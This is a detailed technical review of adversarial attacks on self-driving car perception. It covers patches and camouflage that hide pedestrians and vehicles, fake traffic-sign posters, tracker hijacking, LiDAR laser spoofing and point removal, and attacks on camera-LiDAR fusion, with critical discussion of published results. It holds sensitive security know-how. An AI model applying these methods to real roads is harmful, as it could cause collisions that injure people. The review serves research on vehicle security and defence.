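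Designing an attack pattern to paint on a vehicle requires a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle. A renderer draws the painted model from a chosen angle and distance, the software places the drawing on a photograph of a real scene, and the detector processes the result. The renderer must be differentiable, which means the software can trace each pixel of the drawing back to a point on the paintwork and calculate how to change the paint there. Averaging over views then works as it does for a patch.

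In practice the views interfere with one another, for two reasons given in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025). A distant car covers few pixels, so each distant view adjusts only scattered points of the texture, while a close view adjusts many. And a change that lowers the detector's confidence from one angle may raise it from another. The search can also exploit rendering flaws that no real car has. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), more realistic rendering of the parts not covered by the texture helped the texture keep working in the real world.

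*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits a photograph of the car instead of using a three-dimensional model. The edit gives the car the style of its surroundings, which makes the pattern less conspicuous to people. The paper reports that the patterns transferred to unfamiliar detectors and to physical tests. It also acknowledges that the method doesn't explicitly model the car's shape, materials or changes of viewpoint, so the method lacks the main advantage of a rendered texture.

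Much of the testing on vehicles has used simulators or scale models. Gupta and Passerone cite a camouflage study that used a one-tenth-scale vehicle and the CARLA driving simulator. Pedestrian patches have been tested more thoroughly, perhaps because a sheet of paper on a person's chest is less expensive to make and photograph than a full-size vehicle wrap, which has to be photographed from every side.

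### A pedestrian patch on eleven detectors

The title of an August 2025 study by Cao and colleagues, from the car maker Changan and three universities, refers to detection in autonomous driving, but all the study's targets were pedestrians. The researchers suggest that an attack on vehicles would need only a different target label.

The researchers assumed an attacker with one detector to experiment on and a set of ordinary photographs of people, each about 640 pixels across. They optimised a patch on that detector, then tested it on ten others and on larger images from seven driving datasets, including KITTI, BDD100K and nuScenes. In these digital tests, software pasted the patch onto every person in the picture.

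Cao and colleagues measure success more strictly than usual in one respect, counting a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them at all. Under attack, a detector may draw several small boxes on a person, or a box around the head and shoulders only. The person is then counted as missed under mAP because none of these boxes has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one, but a car would probably still brake. The paper's "practical attack success rate" is the share of images in which at least one person is hidden by the stricter definition.

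The next table gives this rate for patches optimised on YOLO v2, averaged over eight datasets. Cao and colleagues built their method on an earlier one, T-SEA. The random patch contains only noise.

| Detector tested | Random patch | T-SEA | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (used in the search) | 16.4% | 67.2% | 71.3% |
| YOLO v3 | 17.0% | 36.2% | 50.2% |
| YOLO v4 | 18.2% | 23.2% | 31.2% |
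| YOLO v5 | 22.1% | 31.7% | 35.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1% | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| SSD | 18.2% | 35.2% | 49.5% |

The random patch is the baseline for these numbers, since covering part of a small figure with anything makes the detector miss someone in about a fifth of the images. The optimised patch added 55 percentage points to that rate on YOLO v2 but less than 14 on YOLO v5. The patch still had an effect when transferred to other detectors, but lost between two-fifths and three-quarters of it. Rates on the newer detectors YOLOv8, YOLO11 and RT-DETRv2 were 34% to 52%, depending on which model the researchers had used for the search, but those tests had no random patch for comparison.

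That choice of model made a large difference. On the driving datasets, patches optimised on SSD reached an average of 66.0% on the other detectors, compared with 44.9% for those optimised on YOLO v4. The new method improved on T-SEA by about 9 points on average, less than half that gap. T-SEA with SSD (56.8%) did better than the new method with YOLO v2 (47.7%). Each average leaves out the detector used for optimisation, so the sets of tested detectors differ slightly, but not enough to explain gaps of this size.

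The rate can also overstate how well the attack works, because hiding one person is enough for an image to count as a success. If a patch has a 10% chance of hiding any given person, and these chances are independent, an image with five people counts as a success 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Cao and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that missing a single pedestrian can be fatal. That is true of a pedestrian in the car's path, but most people in a street scene are elsewhere, and no attacker can put a patch on all of them.

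### Training on several detectors

A patch optimised on one detector can exploit quirks that no other model shares. Even a retrained copy of the same design may lack them, which could explain why the Faster R-CNN attack that Wang and colleagues retested so rarely worked on their own copy. One remedy is to optimise the patch against several models together, changing it to lower a weighted sum of their confidence scores. A change that lowers one model's score but raises another's does little to reduce the total, so the search favours patterns that work on features the models share.

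T-SEA and Cao et al. imitate this with a single detector. During the search, they randomly disturb the detector's internal layers, vary the photographs, and blank out parts of the patch, so that the search never tests the patch against exactly the same detector twice.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch on two real detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Their method, AdvAD, adjusts the weight given to each detector during the search. They tested the patch on COCO and Pascal VOC, a similar image collection, placing it at the centre of each detected object. The test covered three detectors, but only the results for the third, SSD, measure transfer to an unseen model, because the search had already used the other two.

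These results are mAP values, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. On COCO, SSD scored 52.1 with a plain white patch, 40.1 with T-SEA, 37.5 with an early person-hiding patch called AdvPatch, and 32.1 with AdvAD. On Pascal VOC, the figures were 43.8, 32.8, 28.8 and 26.3, in the same order. AdvAD was the strongest attack on the unseen detector on both datasets, though it led AdvPatch by only 5.4 and 2.5 points. Each rival patch was made using a single detector, which gave AdvAD an advantage apart from its other features.

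Results from the other combinations Zhu and colleagues tried don't show that adding a detector always helps. A patch optimised on YOLOv5 and SSD lowered Faster R-CNN to 33.9 on COCO, while AdvPatch, optimised on YOLOv5 alone, lowered it to 33.6. However, a patch optimised on Faster R-CNN and SSD lowered YOLOv5 to 28.2, close to the 25.2 that AdvPatch achieved using YOLOv5 itself. Similarity between the models probably matters as much as their number. The study doesn't compare AdvAD using one detector with AdvAD using two, which would directly test the effect of adding a detector.

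The adjustable weights, which the paper presents as a main contribution, made almost no difference. The SSD score was 32.1 with adjustable weights and 32.2 with fixed ones. Leaving out the part of the objective that concerns an object's class made the attack stronger on SSD, with a score of 30.3, but weaker on Faster R-CNN.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate physical-world attacks with photographs of printed patches on vehicles and people, indoors and outdoors, and with simulated trucks in CARLA. They describe the success rates of these attacks as high but give no counts, so readers can't tell how often the patch failed.

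### Why the rates can't be ranked

Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on the measure. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, T-SEA lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 53.4, while a pattern designed for T-shirts lowered it only to 62.9. But T-SEA mostly degraded the detector's boxes without removing them, so it completely hid a person in only 26.0% of images, barely more than random noise did. The T-shirt pattern did so in 44.9%.

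The choice of images can also reverse a result. Judged by the mAP of other detectors, the YOLO v2 patch of Cao and colleagues appeared more effective on the small photographs of people (21.0) than on the driving images (37.4), but their own measure showed more success on the driving images (47.7%) than on the photographs (27.5%). People in driving images are usually small, and a small figure is more likely to vanish altogether, while a large one leaves fragments. A random patch would also achieve some of the 47.7%, since merely covering a small figure can hide it.

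Image resolution affects how many pixels of the patch the detector receives, because many detectors shrink every image to a fixed size. If that size is 416 pixels across, a pedestrian 150 pixels tall in a 1,920-pixel-wide driving image shrinks to about 33 pixels, and a patch one-fifth of the person's height shrinks to 6 or 7 pixels. If the original image were 640 pixels wide, the same pedestrian would be about 98 pixels tall after resizing and the patch about 20. Cao and colleagues allowed for this by adding blank borders to some of the training photographs, which makes the people smaller relative to the image.

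Patch size varies between studies, and the difference is not always obvious. Eykholt and colleagues' poster covered the whole sign and transferred to Faster R-CNN outdoors about twice as often as the stickers did. AdvAD scales its patch to the object, so a larger object needs a physically larger patch. A sheet of A4 paper covers about 7% of a box around an adult, but covering the same share of the back of a lorry 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres high would take nine sheets.

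Distance has the largest effect on rates that count video frames, the measure used in *Seeing isn't Believing* and many later papers. If a camera approached at a steady speed, a pattern that worked perfectly within 9 metres and not at all beyond would score 100% when filming started at 9 metres, as in the 2018 stop-sign test. It would score 12% when filming started at 76 metres, as in the 2017 test.

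In a physical test, Cao and colleagues fixed an A4 print to the chest of a pedestrian who stood still, facing a car. They filmed with a phone from inside the car as it approached at about 7 km/h, starting 20 metres away and continuing until it touched the pedestrian. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the paper was blank. With the patch, YOLO v4-tiny lost the person for 2.30 seconds in a row, compared with 0.40 seconds or less for three earlier patches.

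That gap covered roughly the last 4 metres. It was the longest gap in an approach of about ten seconds, so the detector must have found the pedestrian at least occasionally before it. At 7 km/h, a car that had responded to those detections could still have stopped gently. At 50 km/h, the last 4 metres take 0.29 seconds, less than the reaction time that Kaul and colleagues assume for the driving system, so the car would have had to brake before the patch took effect. The patch looks more dangerous when a car pulls away with someone standing just in front of it.

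## Do these attacks work against complete driving systems?

Most patch studies measure the output of a detector that anyone can download. An attacker can't inspect the detector in a production car, and other software decides which of its detections reach the driver or the brakes. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published hiding attacks still work on production cars. They used four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and tried to hide road signs from the systems that recognise signs and display them to the driver. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they used, and call the cars C1 to C4.

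C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The researchers tried six patterns on each pairing, making 30 combinations. The patterns came from three earlier attacks, each optimised once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN. These were the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, the one in *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE, whose developers had reported fooling a single unnamed commercial car. All were transfer attacks, because the researchers had no access to the cars' own models.

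The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign at the moment of passing it. Every car displayed the unaltered signs at the right time on every pass.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from C2 on all three passes. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar research detectors. The earlier rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, at 89.8%, but failed on every car. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest, at 18.9%, but its Faster R-CNN version worked against C2 on every pass.

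The two averages are not directly comparable, because the original papers mostly counted video frames and the car test counted complete passes. Three passes per combination is also very few. An attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. The low speed probably helped the cars too. The last 50 metres take 22 seconds at 5 mph but only about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so the cars had far more chances to spot the sign than they would at normal road speeds.

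Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they didn't test, and assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

### Spatial memorisation

Some of the cars kept displaying a sign that their cameras could no longer see. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed that position. Ordinary tracking also keeps an object after detection fails, but typically for less than three seconds.

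To check this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every trial, even after a minute, while C1 did not keep it in any.

A hiding attack on a car with this memory has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect and store the sign. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose there are *k* such moments, and the attack works at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

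hiding success = *p*^*k*

appearing success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an attack that hides an object has a 90% chance of success at each of 20 independent moments, it works on only 12% of approaches, because it must succeed at every moment. An attack that makes a false object appear needs to succeed only once, so with the same 90% chance it almost always works. Even with a 10% chance at each moment, it would work on 88% of approaches.

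The researchers' own formulas let *p* vary with distance. They calculate the number of moments as

*k* = *d* ÷ (*v* × *t*)

where *d* is the distance at which the system can first detect the sign, *v* the speed of the car, and *t* the shortest sighting that the system will store. For a sign visible from 30 metres at 25 mph, *k* is 2.7 if *t* is one second, but 54 if *t* is 0.05 seconds, the time between frames of a camera that records 20 a second. The true value of *t* is unknown. One second was the shortest sighting the researchers tried, and it was always enough for the three cars with memory. They therefore averaged their results over values from 0.05 to 1 second.

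They applied the formulas to white-box attacks on research detectors, using printed signs filmed outdoors. The pattern by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but would hide it from a car with memory on only 6.6% of approaches. The hiding attack in *Seeing isn't Believing* fell from 87.1% of frames to 45.1% of approaches. The same paper's appearing attack worked in about a third as many frames as its hiding attack, but its success rate with memory included was higher, at 87.6%.

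### Correlation between frames

The formulas treat the moments as independent, but successive video frames show almost the same scene. A pattern that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The table shows how this changes the result for 20 moments.

| Relation between the moments | Hiding success, at 90% per moment | Appearing success, at 10% per moment |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12% | 88% |
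| Four groups of five, each succeeding or failing together | 66% | 34% |
| All succeeding or failing together | 90% | 10% |

Correlation makes hiding attacks easier and appearing attacks harder than the formulas predict. Real approaches lie somewhere between the first and last rows, but nobody has measured where for these cars.

However, correlation between frames can't help a hiding attack that is weak at some distance, because the attack must succeed at every distance and so can't succeed more often than it does at its worst one. The pattern by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. If a car can store the sign within those five metres, the attack can't work on more than about 10% of approaches, however similar the frames are. A fake sign needs to succeed at only one distance, so it works at least as often as it does at its best one. Memory therefore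 favours fake signs over hiding attacks however correlated the frames are, though by an uncertain amount.

It's less clear that memory explains why the attacks failed on the four cars:

| Car and sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Remembered the sign for a minute |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
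| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

C1 resisted every pattern without such memory, and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Poor transfer to the cars' detectors could alone explain all 28 failures. Wang and colleagues suggest only that memory may be a major factor. In support, they calculate that the three attacks would hide a sign from six unfamiliar research detectors on 12.6% of approaches if those detectors had memory. That is closer to the 6.67% they saw on the cars than the frame average of 39.1% is. They don't know why C2's stop-sign recognition was so vulnerable, but they suggest that manufacturers may tune their systems to avoid false alarms, which would make real signs easier to hide.

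### Fake signs and production cars

A later test of production cars used appearing attacks and got very different results. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like advertisements or graffiti to people but like a traffic sign to a detector. An attacker could put one on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign. Their method, DiffSign, succeeded 97% of the time against the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands, across two types of sign and several positions.

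The contrast with 6.67% is consistent with an effect of memory, but memory isn't the only difference, because DiffSign also transfers unusually well to other detectors. The researchers optimised a fake stop sign on YOLOv5, printed it as a 60-centimetre poster, and filmed it outdoors from up to 30 metres away. Six other detectors reported a stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames. A fairer comparison would use hiding and appearing patterns made by the same method on the same cars.

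At night, YOLOv5 detected the fake stop sign in only 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues expect that a car with memory would still display it every time. This is plausible, but they infer it from the earlier work on memory.

A fake sign on the display may only confuse the driver. But some cars, including Teslas, can also respond to signs automatically, so a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision. In simulation, DiffSign caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while the earlier attacks never did. The results reported for production cars cover only what the cars recognised, not whether they braked.

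### From a hidden sign to a traffic violation

Simulation can show how an attack affects the car's behaviour. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that none of the five published stop-sign attacks they simulated made the car run the sign. They then developed SysAdv, which keeps the earlier attacks' methods but optimises the attack pattern for different distances.

Earlier attacks gave equal weight to every size at which the sign might appear in the image. SysAdv instead weights each width *s*, in pixels, in proportion to 1/*s*², because the sign looks small for most of a car's approach at steady speed. The sign's width is inversely proportional to its distance, so if it is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres, it is 60 pixels wide at 20 metres and 120 at 10 metres, and the first doubling takes twice as long as the second. SysAdv also ignores distances shorter than the car's minimum braking distance,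 because a car that first detects the sign there can't stop in time.

The effect was clearest for FTE against YOLOv5 at 35 mph, where the car needs about 20 metres to stop. The original pattern hid the sign in 11.8% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and in 51.6% at 25 to 30 metres. SysAdv raised these figures to 93.4% and 99.7%. The average over the whole approach rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%, and the new pattern didn't work at all between 5 and 10 metres. Yet the car went from never running the sign to running it in all ten trials. Over six combinations of attack and speed, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. With either change alone, it stayed below 30%.

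The original finding of no violations also depended on the settings of the simulated car. Wang and colleagues repeated the 35 mph test with tracker settings from two open-source driving systems, which drop an object after five or six misses in a row. When the car could brake at no more than 3.4 m/s², the original FTE pattern caused violations in 50% and 20% of runs respectively. When the car could brake at 6.0 m/s², the pattern caused none. Harder braking lets the car start braking closer to the sign, where the pattern is less effective. SysAdv caused violations in at least 90% of runs under all of these settings.

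Attacks on pedestrian detection caused more failures than attacks on stop-sign detection. An earlier adversarial T-shirt, unmodified, led to a collision in 47% of runs on average across three detectors and three speeds, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. YOLO v2, the oldest detector, had the most collisions with the original shirt, and some of them may be due to its general weakness rather than the pattern. Still, the T-shirt results indicate that published attacks can affect a complete system, even if the stop-sign results suggest otherwise.

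These tests were partly physical. The researchers filmed printed stop signs from a range of distances, measured how often the detectors missed them, and randomly deleted the simulator's correct detections at the same rate. For pedestrians, they added the pattern to real footage digitally. Random deletion makes misses independent from frame to frame, which probably underestimates the danger when a tracker keeps objects for many frames without a new detection. If a pattern hides an object in 90% of frames, the probability of 40 misses in a row is only 1.5% when the frames are independent, but 90% when the attack either succeeds in all of them or fails in all of them.

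### Attacks on the tracker

An attacker can also exploit the tracker. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, considered a camera that records 30 frames a second and a tracker with settings recommended in earlier research. The tracker starts a track after 6 detections (0.2 seconds) and drops it after 60 misses (2 seconds). To erase an already tracked object, an attack that only hides it from the detector has to succeed in 60 frames in a row. The researchers describe this as requiring a success rate above 98%. If frames were independent, even a 98% rate would produce 60 successes in a row only about 30% of the time.

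Their alternative, called tracker hijacking, needs far fewer frames. It works as follows:

1. A patch on a vehicle makes the detector lose the vehicle's true box and report a similar box slightly to one side.
2. The false box still overlaps the expected position enough for the tracker to accept it as the same vehicle.
3. The tracker infers that the vehicle is moving sideways and predicts its next positions accordingly.
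4. When the attack stops, the true box no longer matches the predicted position. The tracker treats the vehicle as a new object and ignores it for 6 frames, while the false track can continue for up to 60.

An attacker could use this to make a parked car seem to pull out, which might cause an emergency stop, or to make the car ahead seem to leave the lane. In the second case, the real car would be missing from the tracker's output for only 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 3 metres.

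Jia and colleagues tested the hijacking method on 20 driving clips with YOLOv3. Attacking three frames in a row worked nearly every time, whereas only hiding the object from the detector worked in at most 25% of cases unless it lasted until the tracker dropped the object. An attack counted as successful if the tracker no longer linked the vehicle to an existing track. The test did not include a car that had to react, even in simulation. It was entirely digital, and the software calculated a separate patch for each attacked frame. A printed patch can't change between frames, so it remains unclear how well hijacking would work on a road. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) later extended attacks on tracking to pedestrians.

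Some newer driving systems use a single learned model to turn camera images into driving decisions. *AD2* (2026) tested such systems in the CARLA simulator with attacks that interfere with the camera's signal. Disturbing only some frames made the driving significantly worse. According to the paper, attack research still rarely uses closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what its camera sees next. *MetAdv* (2025), a platform for such tests, can pass control commands from a simulation to physical vehicles.

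A complete system may also include a driver and separate emergency braking. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) includes both in its simulation of patch attacks on OpenPilot, a product that steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision.

### Signs compared with vehicles

Results for signs don't apply directly to vehicles, which may be easier to hide in one respect. A stop sign stays in one place, so a car can store its position until it has driven past. The system has to keep detecting a moving vehicle to track its position. An attacker therefore only has to hide a vehicle for longer than the tracker retains an undetected object, perhaps two seconds, rather than for the whole approach.

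In other ways, vehicles are harder to hide than signs. A sign is flat and faces the traffic, while a vehicle has several sides and a patch covers only part of one. Radar or LiDAR can detect a vehicle without recognising it, but neither can read a sign's message as a camera does. Hiding a vehicle also has different consequences from hiding a sign. All 30 combinations in the commercial test concerned the car's display, and a speed limit missing from the display is little evidence of whether the same car would brake for a lorry.

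None of these studies tested whether a printed pattern could hide a vehicle or pedestrian from the detector in a production car. The closest evidence comes from the emergency-light study by Feldman and colleagues, which used commercial cameras but research detectors.

The studies also report no case of anyone using such an attack maliciously on a public road. Feldman and colleagues describe how an attacker could place emergency lights near a road to disrupt passing cars, but the crashes that prompted their work involved no attacker. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because these papers are mainly experiments, not surveys of incidents, and it may be hard to tell afterwards whether a car missed a sign because of a sticker or for some ordinary reason. Manufacturers may not be looking for such cases either. When Feldman and colleagues reported their findings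 to Tesla, the company replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws.

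## Do LiDAR and sensor fusion remove the weakness?

A printed patch changes an object's colours but not its shape, so it has little effect on LiDAR. Most driverless cars combine LiDAR with cameras, so an attacker has to deceive the combined system. Researchers have attacked LiDAR with lasers and specially shaped objects. They have also attacked combined systems, through several sensors at once and through the camera alone.

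### From laser pulses to boxes

The most common type of LiDAR fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and times its reflection. The distance to the surface is

*d* = *c* × *t* ÷ 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* the time between pulse and reflection. A reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 30 metres away, and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres. Pulses in many directions build up a cloud of such points.

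Many detectors divide this cloud into cells and summarise each cell, for example by the average height and brightness of its points. A neural network then detects patterns typical of cars or people and predicts three-dimensional boxes with confidence scores. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that a car just ahead gives about 2,000 points. A distant or half-hidden car gives far fewer. Some of the detectors tested in the paper could recognise a car from ten points, which helps them detect such cars in traffic but also means that they can mistake a few false points for a car.

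### False and missing returns

Older LiDARs accept any pulse of the right wavelength as a reflection of one of their own pulses, so an attacker with a laser can add false points or overwrite real ones. To make the false points form a chosen shape, the attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire and time each pulse to match. Removing an object takes less precision, because a rapid stream of pulses replaces the true readings with random distances and the object's shape disappears from the point cloud.

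Early attacks could add only a few false points to a LiDAR scan. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that replaying pulses did not make Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, detect an obstacle, so the researchers, who could add about 60 points, optimised them against its detector. Sato and colleagues added more than 6,000 points on the same sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, enough to draw a whole car without exploiting any flaw in the detector.

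But of the nine LiDARs in their study, the VLP-16 was the only one on which they could draw a chosen shape. Newer sensors have features that stop the LiDARs of neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, and these also obstruct attackers. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker can't predict the next one. Pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in pairs with a particular gap and rejects reflections that lack that gap.

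Sato and colleagues measured how their laser distorted each sensor's output, then applied the same distortions to recorded scenes and ran detectors on them. Timing randomisation usually made false-car attacks much less likely to succeed, but the benefit depended on the detector's training data. They compared five versions of PointPillars, each trained on a different dataset. With randomisation, the attacks succeeded on average in 10% of cases against the version trained on Apollo's private data, 16% for Waymo, 30% for KITTI, 90% for Lyft and 100% for nuScenes. Only the last two could recognise a car from ten points. Attacks that hide real cars by removing points were generally least effective against these two, so training that protects against one attack may increase exposure to the other.

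The researchers recommend as much randomisation as possible. Their figures don't clearly support this, since the KITTI version detected false cars 2% of the time with the least randomisation and 60% with the most. This may be because they counted any box overlapping the intended position as a success, and widely scattered points may produce such boxes by chance.

Fingerprinting barely affected attacks that add false cars but cut the success of removal attacks by 63% on average. In simulation, a car running Apollo drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary saloon. If the removal attack began 18 metres or more from the saloon, the car hit it in all ten trials with the VLP-16, and did the same with a newer sensor that had timing randomisation. The car never hit the saloon with the Hesai XT32, which uses fingerprinting.

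### Tests at driving speed

These measurements used stationary sensors no more than 10 metres from the laser. The same group then built a roadside device that tracks a moving LiDAR by the infrared light it emits. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The attack began up to 110 metres away. The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two newer sensors, the Livox Horizon (which has timing randomisation) and the Hesai AT128 (which has fingerprinting).

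| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The Horizon result is more worrying. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus another 5 if the system takes 0.3 seconds to react. It therefore cannot stop in time if a pedestrian stays hidden until the car is 20 metres away. Higher speeds did not make the attack noticeably less successful.

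The AT128 result shows a clear effect beyond 40 metres but is harder to interpret at short range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so a 50% attack success rate there is little evidence that the laser added anything.

Fingerprinting also gave less protection than the earlier study had suggested. The original removal attack could erase at most 20% of the points from the AT128 and XT32. A new version, which uses knowledge of when the sensor scans the target area, erased 100% of the AT128's points and 96% of the XT32's in the laboratory. The XT32 had prevented every simulated crash, but outdoors the new attack hid a parked car from it in 98% of frames over 15 seconds.

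Only one vehicle in these tests drove itself. It ran Autoware, another open-source system, and normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at 5 km/h. In a separate trial at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that wasn't there. The vehicle used an older Velodyne sensor, and its software found objects by grouping nearby points, without a learned detector. The group therefore never tested a newer sensor, a learned detector and automatic driving together at road speed. The crash at 5 km/h shows that missing points can lead to a collision, and the 60 km/h runs show that a laser can follow a fast car, but it is an inference that the attack would make a self-driving car crash at road speed.

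Laser attacks are also hard to sustain against moving vehicles, according to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), because they require precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact. The driving tests weaken this argument, but they took place on a straight, flat road, and the device relied on a known sensor height.

Random points in place of a solid scene are also easy to notice. Sato and colleagues suggest that a car could recognise the noise and slow down, and *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to detect the attack. Recovering the hidden scene is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) reports that existing protections don't prevent serious failures such as missed pedestrians, and proposes rebuilding the scene from the full light signal that the sensor normally reduces to points.

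### Objects with misleading shapes

An attack with a physical object needs no aiming or timing. The object's surface can return points in a pattern that the detector misses or misclassifies. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an object that, when placed on a vehicle's roof, hid the whole vehicle from a LiDAR detector in 80% of cases. Gupta and Passerone cite an experiment in which detectors misclassified 3D-printed polyhedrons as vehicles. Mirrors can also mislead LiDAR by reflecting its pulses elsewhere. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) found this in low-speed tests in dry weather with one family of spinning sensors.

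Such objects affect only a small part of the scene, and a shape optimised for one detector may not work on another. But unlike a laser, an object also changes what the camera records, which makes it a threat to systems that use both LiDAR and cameras.

### Early, middle and late fusion

Developers can combine sensors at three stages:

- Early fusion adds information from one sensor to the input of another. For example, software can attach camera features to LiDAR points before a detector processes them.
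- Middle fusion runs each sensor's data through its own network layers, merges the resulting features, and predicts one set of boxes from the mixture. Most current camera-LiDAR models work this way because it gives the best accuracy.
- Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and then compares their boxes. A simple rule projects each LiDAR box onto the image and treats it as the same object as a camera box if their IoU is high enough.

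The security argument for fusion is that an attacker rarely deceives every sensor at once, and one correct reading gives the system the information it needs to detect the object. Two studies tested this argument from opposite sides.

### One object against both sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked both sensors with the shape of a single object. They started with a computer model of an ordinary item, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface until neither detector found it. At each step, they calculated how the new shape would change the image and the point cloud. Their white-box attack targeted the fusion systems in Apollo and Autoware, which combine detections by fixed rules.

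The shapes went undetected more than 90% of the time in recorded KITTI scenes, with 100 scenes for each of three object types. Shapes optimised for one fusion system also worked on another about 75% of the time. A real LiDAR failed to detect a 3D-printed version in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene with both sensors, printed objects went undetected by both at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

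This disproves the assumption that attacking camera and LiDAR together is impractical. However, the attack hides only the attacker's own object, not a pedestrian or another car, so the harm depends on what the object is made of and where it stands. The team tested both sensors physically only at miniature scale. They also left out radar, arguing that radar-based emergency braking would not reliably prevent a crash. They cited a study in which such systems failed to avoid 60% of crashes, but AAA's later tests suggest that emergency braking has improved.

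### An attack through the camera alone

The second study, *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023), optimised printed patches against six camera-LiDAR models that use early or middle fusion. Each model received an altered image and the original LiDAR point cloud. On average, a patch on an object lowered the model's confidence in that object from 0.728 to 0.156. Confidence fell from 0.955 to 0.095 for BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. The LiDAR data helped a little, but the fusion models' average still fell below the 0.3 threshold that Schreier and colleagues used.

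This can happen because early and middle fusion combine camera and LiDAR features before the network detects objects, so distorted camera features can outweigh intact LiDAR ones. How far the damage spreads depends on the design. With a patch on the road surface, four of the six models detected nearby objects as well as before, but the two called BEVFusion lost accuracy across the scene. The mAP of one fell from 0.824 to 0.353 and that of the other from 0.886 to 0.553. A fused detector also called BEVFusion kept 89% of its accuracy under Dong and colleagues' corruptions, so good results against weather and sensor faults are a poor guide to resistance to attack.

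Cheng and colleagues had full access to the models and did not test late fusion, where a camera patch can alter only the camera's own boxes. Their physical test was also partly artificial, because they photographed pedestrians with a printed patch on a closed road and then inserted the pictures into 30 nuScenes frames, keeping the original LiDAR points. Average confidence fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The results are strong evidence that adding LiDAR to a network doesn't by itself protect it, but weaker evidence about what would happen on a moving car.

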